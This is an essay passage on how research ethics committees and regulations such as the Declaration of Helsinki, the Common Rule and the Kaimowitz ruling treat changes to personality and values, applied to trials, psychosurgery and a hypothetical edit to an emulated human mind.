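# How ethics committees assess risks to personality and values, and whether their methods would serve for emulated minds

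## What does an ethics committee judge, and what would an edit to an emulated mind be?

A research ethics committee, usually called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve a study on people before it starts. Such committees developed mainly around the risks of injury, illness and distress, such as a drug damaging the liver or an interview upsetting the person interviewed. But a participant may also leave a study in good health with a different temperament or different convictions about what matters. Trials of psychedelic drugs raise this possibility, as do trials of deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain. A more speculative case is research on an emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to reproduce that person's mind, which an experimenter could then alter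 directly.

### What a committee must find

The main US regulation on research with human subjects is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A). It requires an IRB to have at least five members of varying backgrounds, among them a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board may call in outside experts, who do not vote. A board that reviews a brain implant might therefore include a neurologist, a lawyer and a retired teacher, but it need not include anyone who studies personality.

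The board may approve a study only if it meets every criterion in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020). Researchers must minimise risks by using a sound design that exposes nobody to unnecessary danger and, where appropriate, by relying on procedures that participants are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment. For example, a team that wants recordings from inside the skull can work with patients who need brain surgery anyway. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the importance of the knowledge and the expected benefits to participants, "if any", so a study that offers participants no benefit can still pass. The board counts only risks and benefits that may result from the research itself, so it would not count listlessness that a patient's existing medication had already caused. The Social Security Administration's version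 of the rule, also titled *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, sets the same limit.

Researchers must also seek informed consent from each participant or a legally authorised representative, as Relias Media's *Here's a short version of the criteria for approval* notes. For consent to be valid, the person must be able to understand the study, know its foreseeable risks and be free to refuse. Where appropriate, the research plan must provide for monitoring the data as they come in, so that the team can act if harms are worse or more frequent than expected.

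Consent does not make up for unreasonable risk, even when the volunteer is eager and well informed. UC Davis' *Risks and Benefits of Research*, the university's guidance to its investigators, states that an IRB cannot approve a study whose risks it judges unreasonable in relation to the benefits.

Risk is the probability of a harm together with its magnitude. A one-in-two-thousand chance of a stroke is a more serious risk than a one-in-five chance of a day's headache. The Common Rule has no formula for combining the two quantities, so committee members use judgement. If the expected harm is no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations, the study counts as "minimal risk" and may qualify for lighter review. Nobody can estimate the probability of a personality change unless earlier studies measured such changes. Nor can anyone set its magnitude without first deciding whether it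 is a harm, because while a stroke is bad for almost anyone, becoming less sociable may be bad for one person and welcome to another.

### Personality, values, character and identity

In everyday talk, people don't clearly distinguish between several things that a study might change. Suppose Helen, a sales manager, leaves work for two years to nurse her dying father. She used to be outgoing and quick to anger, and she comes back quieter and more patient. Her *personality*, meaning her lasting patterns of feeling, thought and behaviour, has changed, and a questionnaire would probably detect the difference.

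Helen also turns down a promotion, because she no longer cares much about rank and money but does care about evenings at home. This is a change in her *values*, which are the things she cares about and treats as reasons for choosing, including moral commitments. *Character* is the part of personality and values for which other people admire, blame or trust someone. Helen's friends now trust her with their bad news because of her character, which they would not have done before. Talking less at parties is not a change in her character, because nobody thinks better or worse of her for it.

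Helen has kept her *numerical identity*, which means she is the same individual over time, though an old colleague might say she is a different person. She still owes her debts and is still her daughter's mother. Her *narrative identity* is her sense of who she is, held together by the story she can tell of her life. In Helen's story, her father's illness taught her what she wanted. If she had changed in the same way over a week, after starting a new medicine, her questionnaire scores and choices might be the same, but she might have no story that made sense of them.

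If a committee asked only whether a participant would remain numerically the same person, the answer would therefore be "yes" for nearly every study, and the committee would learn very little about what the study might do to someone like Helen.

### What an emulation is

Discussions of emulation usually start from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of a 2007 workshop. The idea is to scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. If the model is faithful enough, it will behave in essentially the same way as the original brain.

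Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries the brain from one state to the next and g turns states into behaviour. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Real brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny errors grow, so no copy could track its original for ever. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's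 own noise. An emulation that met it would behave as the original might have behaved.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

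According to the roadmap, building an emulation takes rather little understanding of the mind. It requires a complete database of the low-level parts and the local rules by which they change, and someone could have both without knowing how they give rise to intelligence or consciousness. This lack of understanding would make careful alterations difficult, because an experimenter could adjust every connection in the model without knowing which ones make the subject patient or fair-minded.

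Sandberg and Bostrom also define levels of success. An "individual brain emulation" resembles the original brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Higher levels require that the emulation can fill the person's social role, that it has the same kind of conscious experience, and that it is "numerically the same person" or a surviving continuer. The roadmap leaves these higher levels largely unexamined because they are poorly understood and hard to test. They do not list values or character at any level, though an emulation with the right internal and behavioural responses would presumably preserve much of both.

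An *edit* is a deliberate change to an emulation's parameters or structure, made to alter how it thinks, feels or chooses. The experimenter writes new values into the state x or rewrites the brain's rule f, whereas experience changes a person through the inputs I and the brain's existing f.

### How far the work has come

No human emulation exists. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells have been fully proofread. Recording a living brain's activity is harder still. No team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution, even in a worm.

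The fruit fly is the most advanced case among animals with legs. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a full wiring map, or connectome, of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google made the map with the Janelia research campus and others, and it is the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,691 neurons, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026).

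A wiring map is not enough to run a simulation. It gives the number of contacts between two neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each contact and the electrical properties of each cell, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, fills these gaps with uniform guesses. It gives every neuron the same threshold and time constant, and uses a single constant to convert contact counts into strengths. Though crude, the model does surprisingly well. When its users switch on the cells that taste sugar, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026), a Russian-language survey of the work, reports that experimenters checked the model's predictions in live flies, and that some held while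 others failed.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fly. Its video shows a virtual insect that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the published brain code was based on Shiu's model, that Eon had not yet released the link between brain and body, and that the company planned a mouse emulation within two years. Lifelike movement is weak evidence of an upload. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) wired the connectome of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, although a worm has no legs and its connectome contains nothing about walking. Eon may have done better, but its video cannot show whether it has. Six months after Eon's announcement, Mineault concluded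 that "we have not uploaded flies".

Current models also lack neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how whole circuits respond, and plasticity, the change of connections with experience. Both matter a good deal for personality and values because reward and learning depend on them. The model in *The cyborg fly* (2026), one of the newest attempts to join a fly's connectome to a body, includes neither, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that brain models in general still largely omit neuromodulation. An edit to how rewarding something feels would have to act on mechanisms that today's models mostly lack.

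Size is no longer the main obstacle to emulating a brain. A team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. The densest mouse brain map covers only about 120,000 neurons, so most of the larger model's wiring must be inferred. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a supercomputer run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, but notes that the recordings needed to constrain such a model are scarce. The simulated network is as large as a human brain but does not reproduce any particular person's. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, made the same distinction about an earlier project of this kind. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on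 Supercomputer* reports his remark that researchers can match the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

Forecasts for brain emulation come mostly from people in the field. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, gives three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish, and "likely a few decades" for a human. The project lead of the 2025 report reaches a similar view in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The two estimates are not independent, because an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote the 2025 report, and both depend on money that nobody has yet committed. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude from their study the ethics of emulation and the question of whether a person's personality would survive the process.

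### Ana's case

Suppose a team had succeeded in faithfully emulating a human being. Ana, an emulated volunteer, has the memories, habits and attachments of the woman whose brain the team scanned, and she keeps up with her friends. Suppose also that she is conscious in the way any human being is.

A research team offers her an edit that would help her concentrate for longer. It works by weakening the reward she gets from other people's company, so that a message from a friend distracts her less from her task. The edit causes no pain and takes away no function. Her memory, reasoning and speech stay as they were.

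She may also come to care less about her friends, and less about fairness if her pleasure in other people was part of what sustained that concern. Some loss of sociability is a change of personality, and it is close to being how the edit works. Caring less about friends and fairness would be a change in her values, and also in her character if people who used to rely on her found that they no longer could. On most ordinary views she would remain numerically the same individual. Her narrative identity might also remain unbroken, since "I learned to concentrate" is an easy story to tell about oneself.

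Ana will probably approve of the result. The team will put its follow-up questions to someone who enjoys long, quiet days of work and does not much miss company.

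## Do research ethics rules count a change of personality as a harm?

Ana's edit would change her personality without hurting or disabling her. A 1964 international guideline for medical researchers included a principle for this kind of change. Most rules that committees use today do not mention personality, so a committee that wants to weigh such a change must classify it under a broader term, such as "psychological harm" or "integrity".

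### The Declaration of Helsinki

The *Declaration of Helsinki* is a statement of ethical principles for medical research by the World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' associations. It has no legal force of its own, but many committees rely on it. The first version (1964) had only five basic principles. Under the fifth, doctors were to use "special caution" in research where the subject's personality was "liable to be altered by drugs or experimental procedure".

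The fifth principle called for caution in studies that might alter a subject's personality, such as a test of a hallucinogen but not of an antibiotic. The association did not explain what the caution should consist of or call the alteration a harm. Two other principles already required doctors to assess risks and keep them in proportion to the importance of the research, so the fifth presumably added something that ordinary weighing of risks might miss. The 1964 text did not require committee review, so nobody else had to check the doctor's judgement.

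The next version of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975) introduced a requirement that researchers send every protocol to an independent committee for comment. It also changed the wording on personality, requiring researchers in every study to take precautions to minimise the impact on the subject's physical and mental integrity and "on the personality of the subject". The phrase "special caution" moved to a sentence about research that might affect the environment.

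The 1964 and 1975 wordings can lead to different decisions. In a trial of a treatment for crippling shyness, the researchers hope patients will become more outgoing. Under the 1964 wording they could go ahead with care, but under the 1975 wording, read literally, they should minimise the effect they are looking for. The later wording works better for side effects. If two doses control a tremor equally well, the researchers should choose the one that alters temperament less. Both wordings apply whether or not the change leaves the person worse off, so they are broader than a rule about harm.

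| Version | Personality | Mental integrity |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Special caution where research may alter it | Only a general right to "personal integrity", in non-therapeutic research |
| 1975 | Minimise the study's impact | Minimise the study's impact |
| 2000 | Minimise the study's impact | Minimise the study's impact |
| 2008 | No mention | Minimise the study's impact |
| 2013 | No mention | No mention, but a general duty to protect "integrity" |
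| 2024 | No mention | No mention, but a general duty to protect "integrity" |

The World Medical Association (2000) kept the 1975 wording on this point almost unchanged. Its 2008 revision dropped "personality" and asked researchers to minimise the impact on participants' "physical, mental and social integrity". The *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2013) dropped the reference to mental integrity as well, and the paragraph that had mentioned both covers only privacy and the confidentiality of personal information.

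Neither revision gives a reason for what it dropped, so the explanations here are guesses. In 2008 the drafters may have thought that mental integrity already included personality. In 2013 the paragraph stood under the heading "Privacy and Confidentiality", where a clause about mental integrity would have looked out of place, so the drafters may have cut it only to tidy the text.

The latest version, the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), restored neither phrase. *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024), a side-by-side comparison, shows that the privacy paragraph changed only in calling people "participants" instead of "subjects". Doctors must still protect participants' "integrity", which is listed with life, health and dignity but not defined. Two additions might help someone worried about personality. Researchers must now minimise and monitor burdens as well as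 risks, and they should enable participants to share "their priorities and values". But the second is about what participants can contribute to a study, and a researcher could follow it fully without asking whether the study might change those values.

### Nuremberg, Belmont and the Common Rule

The Nuremberg Code, which is older than the Declaration of Helsinki, consists of ten principles that American judges set out in their 1947 judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The Wayne County Circuit Court's 1973 ruling on experimental brain surgery, *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan*, reproduces all ten. The fourth requires experimenters to avoid "all unnecessary physical and mental suffering and injury". Someone who is content with a change of personality is not suffering from it, and whether the change is a mental injury depends on what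 "injury" means, which the Nuremberg judges did not define.

The first principle, on consent, may be more useful. It requires the experimenter to tell the subject about possible effects on his "health or person". A change in what the subject cares about is more naturally called an effect on his person than on his health. On this reading, the code requires disclosure of a possible change in values but leaves open whether the change would be bad.

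The Belmont Report of 1979, which sets out the ethical principles behind the Common Rule, gives examples of the harms that a committee should consider: psychological, physical, legal, social and economic. A change of personality could count as a psychological harm, and also as a social harm if it ended someone's marriage. The report does not settle whether a change can be a psychological harm if the person who changed is glad of it.

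The Common Rule itself neither mentions personality nor defines harm. A committee can therefore treat a likely loss of sociability as a risk and require researchers to measure it. Another committee could approve the same protocol without discussing sociability, and both would comply with the rule.

### Kaimowitz

In the early 1970s an American court faced this question in a case about psychosurgery, brain surgery meant to change emotions or behaviour. Two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, had state funding to study uncontrollable aggression. They planned to recruit 24 men from Michigan's mental hospitals and compare surgery on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, with a drug that acts on male hormones. They found only one suitable candidate for surgery.

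The court called this man John Doe. He had spent 17 years in a state hospital without trial after being accused of murdering and raping a student nurse. He signed a consent form, and so did his parents. Two three-member review committees approved the plans, one for the science and one for the consent. The consent committee consisted of a professor of law and psychiatry, a Catholic monsignor and an accountant. Surgeons were due to put electrodes into Doe's brain in January 1973, but Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal-aid lawyer, heard of the plan, told the *Detroit Free Press*, and went to court. The state withdrew the funding. The judges ordered Doe's release and then still ruled on the general question, because another team might propose the same experiment.

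The judges held that an involuntarily detained mental patient could not validly consent to experimental psychosurgery. Consent must be competent, informed and voluntary, and they found that Doe's was none of these. Hospital staff had made nearly all his decisions for 17 years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. Nobody could give him the relevant facts, because nobody knew what the operation would do. He also had good reason to please his doctors. They controlled whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family, and his release might depend on his cooperation.

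This reasoning would apply almost as well to a dangerous experiment on a prisoner's heart. But the Wayne County Circuit Court also wrote that the law must protect a person from "invasion into his body and personality" without consent, and it added an argument that applies only to the mind. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the expression of ideas. The judges reasoned that this protection would be worthless unless it also covered a person's power to generate ideas. Psychosurgery often blunts emotion, dulls memory and makes new ideas harder to form. Michigan therefore could not perform it on a detained patient, even one who had signed a consent form.

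The judges' reasoning would give someone like Ana only limited protection. They had in mind flattened feeling, weaker abstract reasoning, poorer learning and apathy, most of which tests or daily life would reveal. The free-speech argument hardly applies to a procedure that leaves people thinking as quickly and freely as before, but about different things. The remark about invasion of personality applies only if the person has not agreed to the procedure.

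A law-review comment on *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* treated personality change as the main effect of psychosurgery and described it as "immediate, extensive and irreversible". At the time, there was little sound evidence for or against such a general claim.

### What the National Commission found in 1977

In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which later wrote the Belmont Report, and told it to investigate psychosurgery. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the commission's findings as *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977).

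The commission defined psychosurgery broadly enough to include implanted electrodes and direct stimulation of the brain, but only when the main purpose was to change someone's emotions or behaviour. Electrodes placed to treat epilepsy or Parkinson's disease did not count. If two patients became equally impulsive after stimulation, one treated for depression and the other for a tremor, only the first would have come under the special rules. This is a weakness if the aim is to catch changes of personality, because many of them are side effects.

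Critics and defenders of psychosurgery disagreed about whether changing the self was a special kind of wrong. Some critics doubted that anyone could acceptably consent to a permanent change to the brain, where we locate the self. The philosopher Robert Neville replied that psychoanalysis affects people more profoundly, "at the heart of their character", and that psychoactive drugs affect far more people. If he was right, a deep change of character cannot be objectionable in itself, since few people want to ban psychoanalysis. Neville granted that surgery seemed more drastic because it was direct, variable in its outcomes and irreversible. Those concerns are about how a change happens and whether it can be undone.

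The commission paid for two independent studies of how psychosurgery affected patients, covering 61 adults in total. Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 34 people, 18 of them both before and after surgery. Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack's team at Boston University examined 27 people, all after surgery, and compared them with eight similar patients who had not had surgery.

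More than half of the 61 patients improved significantly. In the Boston group, 14 of the 27 had very good results and said they would have the operation again in similar circumstances. In Teuber's group, nine of the eleven patients with persistent pain had complete or nearly complete relief. A few patients in the two studies became worse. The commission concluded that the surgery had not caused significant neurological or psychological impairment in any of the patients, although the Boston patients found it harder to switch between rules in a card-sorting task, and Teuber's patients had trouble learning a maze by touch.

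These results were good evidence against the claim that psychosurgery always cripples people, but much weaker evidence that it left personality unchanged. To assess safety, the teams tested intelligence, attention, memory, spatial ability, fluency, flexible thinking and movement. They also gave psychiatric tests, interviewed relatives or friends, and recorded jobs and marriages. They might have noticed a marked change of temperament this way, but the commission reported no separate finding on temperament or values. Robert Grimm, a neurologist who submitted testimony, warned that subtle changes in personality might be hard to measure. For most of the patients, no independent team had recorded what they were like before surgery.

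Another witness, John Donnelly of the American Psychiatric Association, testified that modern techniques did not produce personality changes that would outweigh the benefits. He treated a change of personality as a harm to weigh against relief from illness, as a committee would treat headaches or infections. A committee using his approach needs some idea of how large the harm is, and the two studies had not measured it.

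The commission decided against a ban. It recommended that surgeons operate only after a review board, approved by the government specifically for psychosurgery, had checked the surgeon's competence, whether the operation suited the patient, the plans for testing before and after, and the patient's consent. A neurosurgeon, a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a psychologist would advise the board on technical matters. For patients in mental institutions, a national advisory board would first have to find that the procedure had demonstrable benefit for their disorder. Prisoners, involuntary patients and people unable to consent would also need a court's approval, and no surgeon could operate on an adult who objected. The government would collect reports of every operation.

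The commission departed from Kaimowitz by allowing involuntary patients to consent at all. It thought it unfair to deny them a promising treatment on the presumption that none of them could choose freely. It also had evidence about four procedures that the Michigan judges had not considered. Commissioner Patricia King dissented in part. She wanted court review for every patient living in an institution, including those who had entered voluntarily, because the commission had no data showing that voluntary and involuntary patients differed. She thought it "outrageous" to let a review board decide whether such patients could consent.

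The commissioners also held that psychosurgery should be prohibited for any purpose other than treating an individual patient. Ana is healthy and wants to concentrate for longer. In 1977, an operation on a healthy woman for that purpose would have counted as psychosurgery, and the commission would have forbidden it even if she had freely consented. This is the only rule described so far that clearly excludes a case like Ana's, and it does not depend on whether caring less for one's friends is a harm.

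The commission's scheme is not part of US research regulation. The federal rules have additional protections for pregnant women, prisoners and children, but none for brain surgery aimed at behaviour. Several authors have since proposed similar specialist review bodies.

### What safety reports would record

Once a trial has begun, a committee learns of harm mainly through reports of adverse events. An adverse event is an unfavorable medical event during the study, whether or not the study caused it. Some adverse events are classed as "serious", a technical term that refers to their outcomes.

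Martin, an invented participant, joins a trial of a new treatment for depression. The treatment works, and he sleeps well, goes back to his job and enjoys his weekends. All his adult life, even when he was ill, he visited his brother in prison every month and gave a tenth of his pay to charity. Now he does neither. When his sister asks why, he says cheerfully that he no longer sees the point.

Under the US rules for drug trials, an event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes a birth defect or a lasting or significant incapacity, or substantially disrupts the ability to carry on normal life. Doctors may also classify an important medical event as serious if it endangers the participant and may require treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. Martin's change meets none of these criteria. The last criterion concerns ability, and he is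 still able to drive to the prison, even if his sister could argue that visiting his brother was part of his normal life.

Probably no one would record the change as even a minor adverse event. An investigator would first have to hear of it, and Martin has no complaint to make. The investigator would then have to judge it both untoward and medical. How to treat changes that participants welcome is now disputed in psychedelic trials.

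The US National Cancer Institute publishes a standard list of adverse events, graded by severity, called the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). It was made for cancer trials, but researchers in other fields also use it. The list includes "personality change", which version 5.0, from 2017, defines as a conspicuous change in a person's behaviour and thinking. The first three grades are mild, moderate and severe, and the boundary between severe and life-threatening change depends partly on whether the patient needs to be in hospital.

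An investigator cannot tell from these labels where to put Martin. The general scale at the front of the CTCAE helps a little. Grade 1 covers mild symptoms or none, with no need for treatment. Grade 2 covers events that limit activities such as shopping or managing money, and grade 3 covers events that are disabling or limit self-care. Martin has no symptoms and manages his money competently, so he would get grade 1 at most. Someone who became so withdrawn that she stopped washing would get grade 3. The scale measures how far a change interferes with functioning, so a change of values may get a low grade or none if the person still functions well.

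An older edition, version 3.0, assigned grade 1 to a change that did not adversely affect the patient or family and grade 2 to one that did. The effect on Martin's sister and brother could therefore have moved him up a grade. Later editions dropped this distinction.

Severity and seriousness are also separate judgements. An investigator could record a personality change as severe but not as a serious adverse event, because the participant stayed out of hospital and kept her ordinary abilities. In a drug trial, the change would then usually be reported to the sponsor more slowly and receive less scrutiny.

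The Common Rule provides another route, because it requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". These problems need not involve a hospital stay. If several participants changed as Martin did, an investigator who noticed the pattern could report it to the committee on this basis, but she would still have to decide that it amounted to a risk of harm.

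### Psychological continuity and neurotechnology

In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued that advances in neuroscience call for new human rights, including a right to mental integrity and a right to psychological continuity. The first would protect people from unauthorised and harmful manipulation of their brain activity. The second would protect people's identity and the coherence of their behaviour from alteration by others without consent, and could apply even where nobody had suffered neural or mental harm.

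This second right covers Martin better than any safety form does. The researchers would have violated his psychological continuity if they knew that the treatment might weaken his attachments and did not tell him, even though he feels fine, but not if they told him and he agreed. A committee that accepted the right would therefore check carefully whether the consent form warns people in plain words that they may come to care about different things. The right would not help the committee much in deciding whether a fully disclosed change was too large to permit. It also does little to protect the first participants in a new kind of trial, because nobody can warn them about changes that nobody has yet seen.

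UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not a treaty, and each member state decides how to apply it. It covers technologies that directly measure or alter the nervous system, so it applies to brain implants far more than to drugs. Governments should protect mental privacy, autonomy and freedom of thought, as well as bodily safety. A committee reviewing an implant trial would therefore ask how the device might influence a participant's thoughts and choices, whether she can stop the stimulation, and who may see her brain data. The recommendation has no scale for grading a change of values, so a committee that found such a change likely would still have to judge how much weight to give it.

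## What does the minimal-risk standard compare, and does it fit changes of character?

US committees can judge how much a risk matters by comparing it with the risks people already live with, which research ethicists call the comparator. They then don't need to build a scale of their own. This works fairly well for bruises and broken bones, but much less well for changes of character, because ordinary life changes people's characters a good deal.

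### The definition

Section 102(j) of the Common Rule, as given in the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), defines a study as minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort that researchers expect "are not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in a routine physical or psychological examination. Universities still use this wording. For example, it appears in the University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* (updated June 2026), which gives the example of taking a small blood sample from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a laboratory than at the doctor's.

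Guidance on the US National Science Foundation (NSF) website treats risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its magnitude, and mentions duration, intensity and reversibility among the factors that matter. On this view, a permanent loss of warmth towards other people is worse than an equally large loss that wears off in a week.

Suppose a study makes a participant less generous, and the participant feels fine about it. The change causes no discomfort, so it adds to the study's risk only if the committee counts it as a harm.

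If the committee counts a change of character as a harm, it has to choose what to compare it with. The NSF guidance treats daily life, physical examinations and psychological examinations as three alternatives. Comparing a change of character with daily life leads to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with psychological examinations. An intelligence test or a screening interview for depression hardly ever changes a person's values, so almost any lasting change of values would exceed the risks of a routine psychological examination, but daily life changes people's values all the time. If the comparators really are alternatives, a study has to pass only one, and researchers will naturally prefer daily life.

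### What depends on the label

A minimal-risk study may qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or one experienced member reviews the study instead of the whole committee. This reviewer can approve the study but cannot reject it. The study must also belong to a type on a federal list, which includes research on motivation, identity and social behaviour. A listed study qualifies unless the reviewer decides that it involves more than minimal risk, in which case the reviewer must record the reasons. After approval, the committee need not review the study again each year, though another review might be the only chance to notice a slow change in the participants.

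Classifying a study as minimal risk also affects consent. A committee can waive consent for a minimal-risk study if the research could not practicably be done otherwise and the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Researchers who need identifiable data must show that anonymous data would not do, and where appropriate they must inform participants afterwards. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a year of carefully worded newsletters makes subscribers less sympathetic to the poor, and telling them would spoil the experiment. If the committee judges that the newsletters would probably change readers no more than an ordinary newspaper does, the condition about rights and welfare is the only clear obstacle to a waiver.

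The minimal-risk label matters even more for children. When a study offers them no direct benefit, a committee can approve minimal-risk research on healthy children with one parent's permission and, normally, the child's agreement. If the risk is slightly above minimal, the research must be about a disorder or condition that the children have, and both parents must usually agree. A local committee cannot approve anything riskier, but the US health secretary can after consulting experts and the public.

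The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from most committee review if the subjects are adults who agree in advance, and the researchers collect only answers or recordings and protect sensitive information. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and "not likely to have a significant adverse lasting impact". Researchers must also have no reason to expect that it will offend or embarrass the subjects. HHS's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in noise, and dividing a little money between oneself and someone else.

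This is one of the few places where the rule mentions lasting effects, but the effect must also be adverse. If ten minutes of reading about factory farms turned a few participants into lifelong vegetarians, the impact would be significant and lasting, but a committee of farmers and a committee of animal-welfare campaigners might disagree about whether it was adverse. The University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* goes a little further than the federal text. It excludes studies that cause, or try to cause, long-term significant negative change in participants' behaviour, including their attitudes to themselves and others. A committee there would at least have to discuss attitudes, but would still have to decide which changes are negative.

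Trials of brain implants and psychedelic drugs normally exceed minimal risk because of their physical risks, whatever they do to character. The minimal-risk label matters most for gentler studies, such as studies of training courses, games and persuasive texts. It might also matter for an edit to an emulation, which involves no surgery.

### Whose daily life?

Some people lead much more dangerous lives than others. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that if the standard referred to the daily lives of a study's own participants, it would seem to allow researchers to expose children in war zones to enormous risks for other people's benefit. South Africa's Medical Research Council therefore limits the comparison to people "in a stable society".

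Many institutions have adopted a similar solution. Under the University of Washington's minimal risk policy, the reference point is daily life in the general population. The US Defense Department explicitly excludes the dangers that soldiers, police and first responders face on duty, the dangers of high-risk pursuits, and the experiences of people whose illness involves frequent tests or constant pain. For research on prisoners, the federal definition refers to a healthy person.

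The philosopher Ariella Binik argues in *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* that neither of the usual reference groups, healthy children and the study's own subjects, is the right one. She proposes using children who are "not unduly burdened", meaning those who enjoy to a high degree goods such as health, close relationships, interesting things to do and time to play. This group might include a happy child with mild asthma but would exclude a healthy child whose parents beat him.

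These proposals deal with the unfairness of using some people's misfortune to justify harming them. They help less with changes of character, because the experiences that change people's values most are not confined to unlucky groups. Nearly everyone goes to school, and most people have children.

### How committees apply the standard

Chairs of US ethics committees disagree widely about risk, even for familiar procedures. Shah, Whittle and colleagues, in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), telephoned 188 chairs and asked them to rate the risk of procedures on healthy 11-year-olds. A single blood sample was the only procedure that most chairs, 81 per cent, considered minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23 per cent chose minimal risk, 43 per cent a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27 per cent more than a minor increase. One committee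 could therefore approve a study on children that another would reject.

A confidential survey of sexual activity, the one procedure whose dangers are mainly psychological and social, also divided the chairs. Of them, 44 per cent rated it minimal risk and 19 per cent put it in the highest category. Shah and colleagues suggested that a lack of data might explain such disagreements, especially for non-physical risks. None of the procedures was meant to change the child's personality. The researchers questioned chairs individually, and a committee might have reached a more moderate view after discussion.

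In 2005 David Wendler, who co-wrote the survey, and other colleagues tried to supply some of the missing data by collecting published rates of injury and death from ordinary activities. They found that car travel posed the greatest everyday risk of death to healthy children and that sport often injured them. Nobody had comparable statistics on how often daily life harms a child's character, for example by making the child less kind.

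*Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey answered by 148 committee chairs, suggests that committees still find risk hard to judge. Two-thirds of the chairs found early trials harder to assess than later ones. More than a third did not feel "very prepared" for key parts of the task, yet 91 per cent thought their committee did an excellent or very good job. They may have been applying a modest standard, but chairs also have a reason to think well of their own committees. More than two-thirds wanted extra help, such as a standard process.

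The Center for Survey Research's questionnaire, *National Survey of IRB Chairs Regarding the Review of Risks and Benefits* (2022), has a part on neurological trials. It covers animal studies, expertise in neurology and the use of checklists, but has no item on psychological harm or changes of personality. The survey therefore cannot show whether chairs think about such changes.

### A method for comparing risks

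Rid, Emanuel and Wendler published the most detailed standard process of this kind in 2010, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*. They worried that committees relied on intuition, which makes familiar dangers seem smaller than they are. Their method has four steps, which an allergy skin test illustrates.

1. List the possible harms. For the skin test there are six, from the pain of the pricks to death.
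2. Place each harm on a scale of seven magnitudes. A panel of three doctors, a nurse and a philosopher rated local itching as negligible, hay-fever symptoms as small, and a reaction that requires a breathing tube as significant.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is. Hay-fever symptoms or hives that need medicine occur in 11 to 30 tests per 100,000, and the more serious reactions in 2 to 5.
4. Compare each likelihood with that of an equally bad harm in an acceptable ordinary activity.

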